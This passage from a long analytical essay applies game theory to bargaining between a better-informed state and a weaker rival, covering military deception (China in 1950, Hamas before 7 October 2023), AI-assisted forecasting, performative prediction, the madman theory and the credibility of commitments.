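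The hidden troops could not deter the offensive, but troops deployed openly would have been exposed to air attack. Slantchev accepts that by November the United States may have been impossible to deter, in which case China lost little bargaining leverage by hiding its troops.

A strong state may hide its strength to protect its battle plan, even when it could prove that strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many easy and credible ways to reveal what their forces can do. A leader should therefore not treat an opponent's silence as proof of weakness.

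### AI analysis against deception

AI could help the leader uncover what the weaker side hides, but Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that it may also make military deception more effective. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, because neither side could be sure of finding all the other's weapons. Others fear that advanced AI could instead create opportunities for a disarming strike.

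The fog would come from several kinds of deception working together. Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* lists AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception among them. Geist thinks total awareness is out of reach because reasoning under uncertainty is difficult even with better sensors. The notes to his interview with War on the Rocks, *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), raise the possibility that deception could have the advantage.

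A forecasting model learns from patterns that a rival can change. It may learn, for example, that armies move fuel before they attack. A rival that knows this can move fuel without intending to attack, or make decoys that produce the same signs. Synthetic recordings and images can do harm even if the leader believes none of them, because they give the leader more reason to doubt genuine ones.

The usual reply is that a deception has to fool every sensor. A hidden division still buys food, uses telephones and occupies railway lines, and the faked evidence of all these activities has to be consistent. In the earlier example, deception was worth at most 0.20 to a high-cost rival. If fooling each sensor cost 0.02, deception would be unprofitable against a leader with more than ten sensors. The chance of being caught also grows with the number of sensors. If each of ten independent sensors had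 a 20% chance of exposing the deception, it would have about an 11% chance of going undetected.

This reply is weaker when applied to a government's resolve, which leaves fewer traces than an army. It also depends on the sensors failing independently. If one model interprets all ten feeds, or one mistaken belief shapes how analysts read them, a single false story may be enough to deceive the stronger side.

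To deceive the leader, a rival also has to know which channels the leader is watching. German submarines in the Second World War regularly reported their positions in the Enigma cipher, which the Allies had secretly broken. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, finds that sinkings of Allied ships fell by 80% in the days after such reports. A navy that trusts its cipher has no reason to send false positions. The leader can therefore protect itself from deception by keeping its sources secret, though acting on their information risks exposing them.

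### Hamas and Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had watched Gaza closely for years with sensors and intercepts. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports newly cleared findings about five unusual signs that Israel saw on the eve of the attack. Dozens of SIM cards became active, rocket and anti-tank units moved, and Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, entered an emergency shelter. According to The Yeshiva World's *MISSED IN THE DARK*, Israeli officers read the signs that night as routine activity or an exercise.

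Bergman and Robovitz (2026), in a Hebrew investigation for the Israeli news site ynet, describe a deception plan that Hamas drew up in 2016. By their account, the plan led Israel to believe that even the preparations it could see were not for a real attack. A hundred SIM cards came on in Gaza on Yom Kippur in 2022. Hamas held deliberately noisy exercises, which Israelis took for showing off, and used a fake television series. It also kept digging tunnels after Israel had built an underground barrier.

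Hamas let Israel see many of the signs of its attack and supplied an innocent explanation for them, whereas China hid its army in 1950. More sensors would have helped Israel less than the reply to Geist suggests, because an exercise could explain both the SIM cards and the moving units.

The effect of such a deception depends on what the analysts already believe. Suppose they put the chance of an attack on a given night at 1 in 1,000, and a certain sign always precedes an attack but also appears on 1 in 1,000 other nights. When they see the sign, their estimate rises to about 50%. If false alarms make the sign ten times as common on ordinary nights, their estimate rises to about 9%. If there are no false alarms but the analysts wrongly start from 1 in 100,000, it rises to about 1%. With both the false alarms and the wrong starting estimate, it rises to about 0.1%.

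Israel's starting belief was badly wrong. It had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault more than a year earlier, but officials had judged it beyond the group's abilities. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the army had misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated what the group could do. *‘Shocking Lack of Understanding' of Hamas’s Intentions, Internal Report Reveals* (2026), in The Jewish Press, reports that Ronen Bar, who headed the domestic security agency Shin Bet, apparently had no idea what Hamas was planning.

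Israeli critics also blame Israel's own habits. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees the same patterns that preceded the surprise attack of 1973, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in understanding the other side's culture. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a reserve general assigned to investigate the failures, also blames reliance on technology.

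Israel's misreading of Hamas therefore probably mattered more than Hamas's deception. Hamas failed to keep its most important secret, the attack plan, and its false alarms worked so well because Israeli officials already thought a large attack unlikely. But years of deception may have helped form that belief, so the two causes are hard to separate. Some of the noisy exercises may also have been real training, which would have dulled Israeli suspicion whether or not Hamas intended it to.

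The inquiries so far leave room for doubt because the army and Shin Bet investigated themselves, and blaming a skilful enemy could make their mistakes look more excusable. On the third anniversary of the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports critics' warnings that further delay makes lost evidence and confused testimony more likely.

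## Forecasting a rival who knows it is being forecast

Hamas misled Israel's analysts with false alarms. A rival can also defeat a forecast without deception, by working out what the leader expects and doing something else.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928 and illustrated it with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees his enemy Moriarty by taking a train to Dover that also stops at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Neither man can settle the matter by thinking harder, because Moriarty could reach any conclusion that Holmes reaches.

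### Forecasts that change what they predict

Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the argument from Morgenstern to the present. Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which a false rumour of failure leads depositors to withdraw their money until the bank does fail.

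In a crisis, a public warning of an attack may lead the target to reinforce its border, so that the attacker gives up. But a forecast of war may also make war more likely by leading each side to mobilise for fear that the other will.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it. Suppose the leader publishes a probability P that its rival will attack a neighbour. The neighbour prepares more thoroughly when P is higher, so the true chance of attack is 0.60 − 0.50P. If the leader publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30%, and if it publishes 30%, the chance is 45%. A forecast of 40% is correct, because the chance of attack is then also 40%.

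The proof mainly requires that the predicted quantity stay within fixed bounds, as a probability does, and that the reaction be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, the curve must then meet the diagonal line where the two are equal.

A forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast may never get it right, even when a correct forecast exists. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read the theorem to mean that repeated correction would succeed. In the example, repeated corrections do approach 40%. But if the neighbour reacted more strongly, so that the chance of attack was 0.90 − P, a leader that began by publishing 90% would alternate between 90% and zero forever, although 45% would be correct.

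To find the correct number directly, the forecaster must know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this so demanding that forecasters may never find the number even where it exists. The difficulty was clear before the invasion of Ukraine, when France and Germany doubted American warnings for months.

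The neighbour's reaction may also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose it reinforces its border only if the published forecast is above 50%, and reinforcing cuts the chance of attack from 70% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any other is too low, so no published number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

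Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If both sides mobilise whenever the published chance of war is above 50%, and mobilising raises the true chance from 10% to 90%, then a published forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate. A leader that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast.

Machine-learning researchers study these problems as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and others introduced in 2020, in which the data depend on the published forecasts. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the reaction, by choosing at random between nearby numbers. In the border example, the leader could randomly publish 50% three times in five and 51% the rest of the time, and attacks would follow about half of its forecasts.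 But attacks would follow 70% of the 50% forecasts and only 20% of the 51% forecasts.

Forecasts can be right on average and still be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event always stays within one percentage point of the published forecast. Forecasts close to 50% match the outcomes on average but give almost no idea which outcome will occur. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be right 99% of the time, because publishing it would help bring about the outcome it predicts.

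A leader may also want to publish a forecast that steers events, even if this makes the forecast less accurate. In the border example, publishing a 90% forecast of attack cuts the chance of attack from 70% to 20%, so the forecast is badly wrong but works as a warning.

### Whether a rival can always defy the forecaster

A leader can avoid these problems by keeping the forecast secret, unless the rival can work out what it is. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person who cares more about proving a forecaster wrong than about which option is otherwise best. If this person knows everything the forecaster knows and has time to repeat the calculation, they can work out the forecast and do something else. Any forecast derived from that information would then be false, even if the forecaster kept it secret. Scriven thinks this is a deeper limit than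 the trouble with published forecasts, which a forecaster can avoid through secrecy.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that the argument tacitly assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations. To predict what the rival will do, the forecaster has to work through the rival's calculations, and the rival has to repeat the forecaster's, including the forecaster's model of the rival. The more computing either does, the more the other needs, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both could ever finish. The forecast is correct if only the forecaster finishes, but the forecaster has to guess if only the rival does.

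On this view, a powerful enough forecaster could predict any given rival, and a powerful enough rival could escape any given forecaster. A leader with far more computing power than its rival should therefore win such a contest.

But the rival can defend itself more easily by letting a random device choose for it. Scriven points out that if the device chooses among n options, the forecaster has only a 1/n chance of being right. Lewis and Richardson accept this, though they note that people who do this are still at least as predictable as the device they use. The device's unpredictability is enough for a weak state facing a leader with much better AI.

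Scriven also advises the forecaster to save good secret forecasts until there is a very large gain to be made, because each time it acts on one, the rival may realise what has happened and start choosing at random. He adds that a forecaster with a mysterious skill can succeed only while the skill remains a mystery. This would apply to a secret AI system as much as to a codebreaking office.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

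Scriven's rival tries to be unpredictable, but Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that ordinary self-interest can be enough to make prediction fail.

Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. Player A wins a prize if the pennies match, and player B wins one if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, and both know this, each should choose at random with even odds. Each player can then predict the other's odds but not the other's next move.

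Suppose the prizes are an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies fall, and neither player knows the other's tastes. If both choose a side for certain, one of them loses. The loser would have switched sides if they had predicted the other's move, so at least one player predicted badly. For both to predict well, one of them has to choose at random, but a rational player does that only when heads and tails are equally attractive. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes would have to make the two sides equally attractive at exactly that probability, and the chance of this is zero.

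That simple argument covers players who think only about the current day. Foster and Young prove that the problem remains when players plan ahead, whatever they believe at first and however they learn. In games of pure conflict like this one, with small private differences in what the players want, someone's forecasting errors never fade. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove more broadly that no process of learning or adjustment that meets a minimal set of requirements can be relied on to reach equilibrium in every game.

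Foster and Young's theorem is less of an obstacle for a leader with an information edge than it may appear. It assumes that the players learn only from each other's moves, while the leader may also have access to the rival's files. It also shows only that at least one player fails to predict, and that player could be the rival.

### A launcher at one of two sites

Suppose the rival has one mobile missile launcher and two places to hide it, and each evening an officer tosses a coin to choose the site. Even if the leader has a perfect model of the rival, it can't do better before the toss than give each site a probability of one half, because the officer doesn't know the answer yet either.

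After the toss, the leader can discover the launcher's location by intercepting the crew's orders or watching the launcher move. If a satellite identifies the right site 90% of the time, the leader's chance of finding the launcher rises from 50% to 90%. The leader should therefore spend its money on sensors and intercepts, since a better forecasting model would not improve that chance.

A model helps only if the rival's choices are less random than the rival thinks. If the officer skips the toss on cold nights and uses the nearer site, so that the launcher is there 70% of the time, a model that has learned this pattern will be right at least 70% of the time. If a computer generated the random choices in advance, the leader could also steal the list.

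More sites make the leader's task harder. In one of Scriven's examples, the United States has to guess which city a Soviet missile will hit, and has a 75% chance of stopping it if all the interceptors are in the right place. The defence works 37.5% of the time with two possible targets and 15% of the time with five. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Thomas Schelling describes randomising when missiles are fired from hardened silos, so that the silos are not all open and vulnerable at a predictable moment.

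### Why a coin toss does not hide a reservation point

Unlike military planners, a state deciding whether to accept a demand usually has no good reason to choose at random. Suppose the rival has the high cost of war, 0.25, so that war is worth 0.15 to it, and the leader demands 0.80. Accepting gives the rival 0.20. If it tossed a coin to decide, it would get 0.175 on average, which is 0.025 less. If the leader demanded 0.90, the rival would do better to fight, and tossing a coin would again leave it 0.025 worse off.

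The launcher case is different because the rival gains when the leader guesses wrong. A rival that prefers a deal to war gains nothing by surprising the leader with a refusal. Scriven's argument applies only to someone who values the surprise more than the difference in payoff between the options, which is 0.05 here. A proud government might, but a leader that knew this could ask for slightly less, and the rival would then accept.

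Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of game. In pure conflict, a player randomises to stop the opponent from anticipating its moves. In games that mix conflict with common interest, a player often wants the opponent to anticipate it correctly. A state fighting a limited war may want to make its limits clear while sending out aircraft at random times within them.

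Hiding the launcher can change the bargain even when the leader knows the rival's reservation point. Suppose the leader can strike one site at the start of a war, and wins 70% of the time if it destroys the launcher and 50% of the time if it misses. The rival's cost of war is 0.15. If the launcher stays at a known site, the leader's chance of winning, p, is 0.70, and the rival will accept demands up to 0.85. If the rival tosses a coin to choose between two sites, p falls to 0.60 and the most it will accept falls to 0.75, a gain of 0.10 for the rival. The leader can calculate this new limit exactly without knowing where the launcher is.

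If the leader saw the result of the toss, it would be stronger in a war but the rival's limit would not change, much as with secret access to the rival's command networks. This could cause a war if the launcher mattered more. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time after destroying the launcher and 30% after missing it. The rival's limit is still 0.75, but with a war cost of 0.10 the leader would now expect 0.80 from fighting, which is above that limit.

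A coin toss leaves the reservation point visible, with two exceptions. The first is a random choice that changes the reservation point itself. In the earlier example of secret arming, the rival armed 44% of the time, and whether it had armed determined how much it would concede. With a perfect model, the leader would know the 44% probability but would still have to see the weapons to know whether the rival had armed.

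The second exception is a rival that is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and so loses nothing by randomising. An example is the rival that accepted a large demand 38% of the time because the leader might have been bluffing. A strong leader could know the rival's beliefs and war costs perfectly and still be unable to predict its answer. Asking for slightly less might not have helped, because the rival could have taken the smaller demand as a sign of weakness.

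### A reputation for unpredictability

Some rulers want to seem unpredictable when they bargain. Richard Nixon's "madman theory" was that adversaries would be more careful if they feared an impulsive American president. According to *Four Types of Madness* (2019), Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the idea earlier, treated unpredictability as one of two aspects of madness that can help in coercive bargaining.

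Unpredictability alone doesn't help the rival in the ultimatum game. Suppose a high-cost rival has a ruler who rejects one offer in three, whatever the terms. The leader has no reason to ask for less, because a smaller demand is just as likely to be rejected. It still demands 0.85, so the rival faces a one-in-three risk of war and gets no better terms.

The ruler does better if large demands are more likely to provoke a refusal. Suppose the ruler always accepts 0.65 but rejects anything higher with probability m. Demanding 0.85 is then worth 0.85 − 0.35m to the leader, which is less than 0.65 if m is above 4/7 (about 57%). A leader that believes m is this high will demand only 0.65, and the rival keeps 0.35 instead of 0.15. This reputation works because the leader can predict that a large demand would probably lead to war.

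A leader who can read the ruler's private papers may discover that the madness is an act. According to a commentary published by H-Diplo | ISSF, Donald Trump argues that a state can gain by appearing unpredictable even if it has carefully planned its actions. Such a plan is a weakness against a well-informed leader, because finding it would bring the demand back up to 0.85. The commentary *Rebirth of the madman theory?*, from AM 920 The Answer, argues that Nixon's approach depended on the scarcity of information during the Cold War, which kept observers from quickly working out what was going on when a president appeared unhinged. Even then, Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969 did not end the Vietnam War, though it seems to have made Moscow more cautious.

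Analysts have also criticised the tactic for reasons that don't depend on an unusually well-informed opponent. Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, think it is unlikely to bring Trump future successes. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) reports that the economist Sandeep Baliga uses game theory to argue against keeping enemies guessing. These criticisms concern American presidents, though, and a weaker state with less to bargain with might find the tactic more useful.

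A ruler who really is erratic poses a harder problem. Suppose the ruler's cost of war depends on their mood, and is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25 on the day the answer is due. The ruler's reservation point is then random without the ruler choosing to make it so. Because the ruler doesn't know the cost beforehand, even a leader with a perfect psychological profile does no better than one with no intelligence source, and goes to war half the time. The leader would learn more from a source who saw the ruler that morning than from a better model of the ruler's character.

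## Whether being transparent makes the weaker side's commitments more credible

A rival that has decided to refuse a bad deal wants the leader to know it, even if it also wants to hide its missile launchers. If the leader can read the rival's files, the rival may find it easier to prove that it will refuse. The leader's information edge could then leave the leader with a smaller share of the settlement.

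Schelling (1980) explains the tactic with a house that is worth $20,000 to its only buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and must forfeit $5,000 if the price paid for the house is more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a binding commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later choices. The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise the seller holds out for more, and the buyer has given up flexibility without gaining anything.

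Transparency makes the weaker side's real commitments more credible and exposes its false ones. Governments often say that their hands are tied, and outsiders can seldom tell whether this is true, but a rival that reads their cabinet papers can check.

### A perfect predictor in a game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The table ranks each driver's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the predictor's rank first.

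| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The predictor always foresees the opponent's choice and makes the best reply. If the opponent swerves, the predictor drives straight and the opponent gets 2. If the opponent drives straight, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash and the opponent gets 4. An opponent who knows about the predictor's ability therefore drives straight. The predictor then gets 2, whereas two drivers without foresight might both have swerved and got 3 each.

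The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he points out that it arises only if the opponent knows about the predictor's ability. It is also uncommon, occurring in only six of the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties.

Brams resolves the paradox by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, the drivers' first choices only set a starting point. They then take turns to switch or stay, and each looks ahead to where a switch would lead. If both have swerved and the predictor switches to driving straight, the opponent can do the same. The predictor then has to swerve again and gets 2 instead of 3, so it does better to keep swerving. An opponent who starts by driving straight isn't safe either, because the predictor can switch to driving straight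 too and leave the opponent to avoid the crash. Brams and Ismail (2019), in *Farsightedness in Games*, find that this kind of foresight stabilises cooperation in 16 of the 19 conflict games where cooperation would otherwise be unstable.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses only once. He and Brams can both be right, because they are discussing games with different rules. Brams's solution applies to a state in a crisis only if its opponent can still back down, which a binding commitment is meant to prevent.

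### A rival that refuses to concede more than 0.55

In the running example, war is worth 0.50 to the leader and 0.25 to the rival, and a fully informed leader demands 0.75. Suppose the rival first binds itself to refuse any demand above 0.55, and the leader sees this. Any higher demand would now start a war worth only 0.50 to the leader, so the leader demands 0.55. That is 0.20 less than before, and the rival keeps 0.45 instead of 0.25.

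The commitment has the same effect as letting the rival make the only offer. The rival could do better still by setting its limit just above 0.50, but to do so it has to know that the leader would fight rather than take less than 0.50. This is hard to know when the rival knows less about the leader than the leader knows about it.

Suppose the rival knows only that the leader's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The rival then does best by committing to concede no more than 0.575. A leader whose cost is below 0.025 would rather fight than accept that, so the risk of war is 12.5%. Without the commitment there would be no war, because the leader would demand 0.75 and the rival would accept. The commitment still raises the rival's average payoff from 0.25 to about 0.40.

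### How a state can bind itself

A rival that has promised to refuse a demand for 0.65 will want to break its promise when the demand arrives, since accepting leaves it 0.35 and war only 0.25. The promise is credible only if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. If the rival loses an extra 0.20 by accepting any demand above 0.55, the leader cannot get more than 0.55. If it loses only 0.10, the leader demands 0.65 and the rival accepts, ending up with 0.25 after the penalty, the same as it would have had without a commitment.

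Schelling describes several devices that governments use:

- A government can send a negotiator with fixed instructions and make it impossible to change them before time runs out.
- A legislature can limit by law what the executive may concede, and then not meet again until the talks are over.
- Leaders can make public statements that stir up opinion at home, so that any concession looks like appeasement.

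A state can also station forces where an attack would hit them. The Western garrisons in Berlin during the Cold War could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American, British and French soldiers and made it hard for their governments to stay out. A weak state can invite an ally to station troops on its soil for the same reason, although this commits the ally more than the host.

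The leader can see a law, a speech or a garrison without spies. Its information edge matters more for finding ways the weaker side could get out of a commitment, such as a secret fallback position or a clause that lets ministers suspend the law. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies a related problem in which an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others.

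At the Washington naval conference, the Americans decoded Japan's telegrams and learned that it would accept 60% of US tonnage as a fallback. If Tokyo had really forbidden its delegates to go below 65%, the Americans would have learned that from the same telegrams and found it more convincing than any speech. Even then, Hughes might have waited for Tokyo to change its mind, because the delegates could get new instructions by telegraph, unlike Schelling's ideal negotiator, who is too far away to receive any.

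An intercepted statement of resolve is not a commitment either. Tōgō's telegram of July 1945 showed the Americans only what Japan's government then intended, and that government could still change its mind the next month.

A leader may also be able to undo the other side's commitment. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. That person would agree, because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A leader with good intelligence knows whom to approach, such as a party leader who could change the law or an ally who might withdraw its troops.

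Whether commitment helps a player also depends on which commitments the player can make. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) proves that a player who can visibly commit to any strategy does at least as well as when both players choose at the same time. But *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, finds that a player who can make only certain commitments can end up worse off than if neither player could commit.

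### When both sides can commit

The leader could try to commit first. According to Schelling, if both sides know each other's limits and either can make a binding offer, the first to do so wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before receiving the other's, which would leave them stuck with incompatible positions.

For example, suppose the leader can commit to a demand of 0.70 and the rival can commit to a limit of 0.55. If neither commits, they split the surplus and settle at 0.625. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

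| | Rival stays flexible | Rival binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays flexible | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Leader binds itself | 0.70, 0.30 | War: 0.50, 0.25 |

Each side ranks these outcomes as the drivers do in a game of Chicken. If each must choose without seeing the other's choice, then in one equilibrium each binds itself 60% of the time. War follows in 36% of cases, and the average payoff is 0.58 for the leader and 0.33 for the rival.

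Suppose the leader sees the rival's choice before making its own, and the rival knows this. The rival binds itself, the leader stays flexible, and they settle at 0.55. Compared with the earlier equilibrium, in which the leader lacked this information, there are no wars, but the leader is 0.03 worse off and the rival 0.12 better off.

A leader that committed itself before the rival did would get 0.70, but only if the rival could see the commitment. The rival cannot read the leader's files, so the leader has to commit through public devices such as laws and speeches. The transparent side has an advantage here because it can also make a private commitment believable.

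### Refusing to look

The leader could also escape the paradox by not looking at what the rival has done. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this in a laboratory. Two players each demand part of 100 points, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Before the first player makes a demand, the second chooses whether to see it. A second player who looks should get almost nothing, because the first can demand 99 and leave one point. If the first player knows that the second has refused to look, the second can expect an even split.

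When the first player could observe the refusal, fewer than 40% of second players initially refused to look, but more than 85% did so by the end of 15 rounds. When the first player could not observe it, only about 18% refused on average. People can learn that knowing less sometimes helps them, but learning this takes time, and knowing less helps only if the other side can see that they don't know.

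A government can announce that it has stopped reading its rival's telegrams, but this would be very hard to prove, because the rival has no way to check and good reason to doubt the claim. Actually stopping would also deprive the government of whatever else it was learning from the telegrams.

Lindsey argues that ignorance can work as a commitment, because a state that doesn't know it would lose a war can credibly threaten to start one. A better-informed state would be bluffing. In June 1994, during a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, American officials were sure that North Korea would lose a war. But they feared that its rulers might not know this, because their advisers were afraid to tell them. The crisis ended with a deal in which North Korea froze its nuclear activities and the United States promised it two reactors worth $4 billion to $5 billion. Lindsey thinks the United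 States would not have had to offer anything if it had been confident that North Korea's rulers understood the military balance.

The case is suggestive, since the better-informed side made concessions partly because of what it believed about its rival's ignorance. But the United States also wanted the nuclear freeze, and might have had reasons to make concessions for it even without a threat of war.

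A leader with a well-known information edge would struggle to use the same tactic. In Lindsey's model, an attacker can decline to learn how a war would go, and the defender sees this. The tactic is certain to work only if the attacker is unlikely to have learned in secret. Suppose the defender values keeping what it has at 1, conceding at 0, a short war it would lose at −0.5, and a long war fought from a strong position at −1. The tactic is then certain to work only if the chance of secret learning is below one in six. Above that, the defender may resist in the hope that the attacker has secretly learned that it should not fight.

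Lindsey reads the Iraq War as a failed attempt at this tactic. The Bush administration never asked for a new high-level assessment of Iraq's weapons and kept its war plan from most intelligence analysts. It hoped a credible threat would drive Saddam Hussein into exile or provoke a coup, but he resisted. The evidence about Iraqi motives is thin, and wishful thinking in Washington could explain many of the same decisions.

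### When the leader may misread the commitment

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader sees the rival's commitment without error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error can wipe out the advantage of committing first.

To see why, suppose that binding itself lowers the rival's payoff by 0.02, for instance through political favours, and that the leader's source is right 99% of the time about whether the rival has done so. If the leader is sure that the rival will bind itself, it will dismiss any report that the rival hasn't as a mistake and demand 0.55 regardless. But then the rival can skip the commitment and keep the 0.02. If the leader expects that instead, it will dismiss any report of a commitment and demand 0.75, so a rival that did bind itself would only end up at war. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises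 is therefore the one where the rival makes no commitment.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out random choices. If the two sides can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, the rival then binds itself 99.7% of the time. When the source reports no commitment, the leader tests the report by demanding 0.75 about one time in ten, just often enough to keep the rival from cheating. The rival's payoff is almost exactly the 0.43 it would get with a perfect source. If the source is right only 80% of the time, the rival still binds itself 94% of the time, and the risk of war is about 3%.

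Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games, at least one outcome reached when commitments are observed perfectly stays roughly the same when they are observed with a small error.

Experiments also support the view that commitment survives imperfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a game in which committing to a tough move paid the first player 4.80 German marks if the second gave way, compared with 3.20 marks in the equilibrium without commitment. When the second player had a 1% chance of seeing the wrong move, 13 of 20 first players made the tough move in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10% chance, the number rose from 7 to 14 over the same rounds. Second players who saw a signal of a tough move almost always gave way, without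 questioning whether the signal was false.

Theories of how players learn are less encouraging. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several learning processes and finds that most of them can lead to the outcome players would reach without commitment, even when errors are very rare. Governments also get far less practice than the students did, since they rarely face the same crisis twice.

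A small cost of checking a commitment can undermine it as much as a small error in observing it. If the leader is sure that the rival has bound itself, it won't spend anything to check, and the rival then has no reason to bind itself. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that this removes the value of committing in many standard games, though the value returns if players are less than fully rational. The problem may be smaller for a leader with a large information advantage. If it already monitors the rival with satellites and software for other reasons, checking one more fact costs almost nothing.

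### Promises and two-way transparency

Being readable can make both promises and threats credible. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to become someone who keeps agreements even when they would gain by breaking them, because others will then offer better deals. His argument only requires people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

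Suppose the leader can withdraw troops from the border if the rival promises not to exploit the gap. If the rival keeps its promise, both sides gain 0.05. If it breaks the promise, it gains 0.10 and the leader loses 0.10. The leader withdraws only if it concludes from its intelligence that the rival will keep its word. If that conclusion is right 80% of the time, a sincere rival gains 0.04 on average and an insincere one gains 0.02. The rival does better by being sincere whenever the leader is right more than two thirds of the time. If the rival were opaque, the leader could not tell whether it was sincere and would keep its troops in place, so the rival would gain nothing from sincerity.

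The rival's transparency doesn't make the leader's own promises more credible, because the rival cannot read the leader. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of program equilibrium shows what two-way transparency could add. It applies even to a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Each side hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other's program. One such program keeps the agreement only if the other program is identical to itself. If both sides choose it, both keep the agreement, and neither can gain by switching, because the other's program would detect the change and break the agreement.

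This solution fails if the leader can read the rival's program but the rival cannot read the leader's. The rival's program must then either keep the agreement or break it, regardless of what the leader has chosen. If it keeps the agreement, the leader gains by breaking it. The rival expects this and breaks the agreement first.

The same gap can make a threat fail. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion works only if the target believes the challenger will punish defiance and show restraint if the target complies. A rival that concedes 0.75 has to trust the leader not to demand more later. The leader could make its promise of restraint more credible by letting the rival see some of its plans and decisions, but that would give up part of its information advantage.

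## Commitment problems that better information leaves in place or creates

Conceding is most dangerous for a rival when the leader will be stronger later. Powell shows that a rival in this position may fight even when each side knows everything about the other, because the leader cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger.

Suppose the two states divide a new prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year's tolls from a strait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize next period is worth 0.9 as much as one today, so the whole stream is worth 10. If the states fight, the winner gets the stream, but the war leaves the leader 0.10 and the rival 0.15 worse off in every period from then on. The leader would win with probability 0.6 if they fought today and 0.9 if they fought in any later period.

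War today is worth 0.25 a period to the rival, or 2.5 in total. The most the leader can offer today is all of this period's prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rival would expect nothing from a war, so the leader would demand everything and the rival would have to agree. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the rival, less than the 2.5 it expects from war, so it fights.

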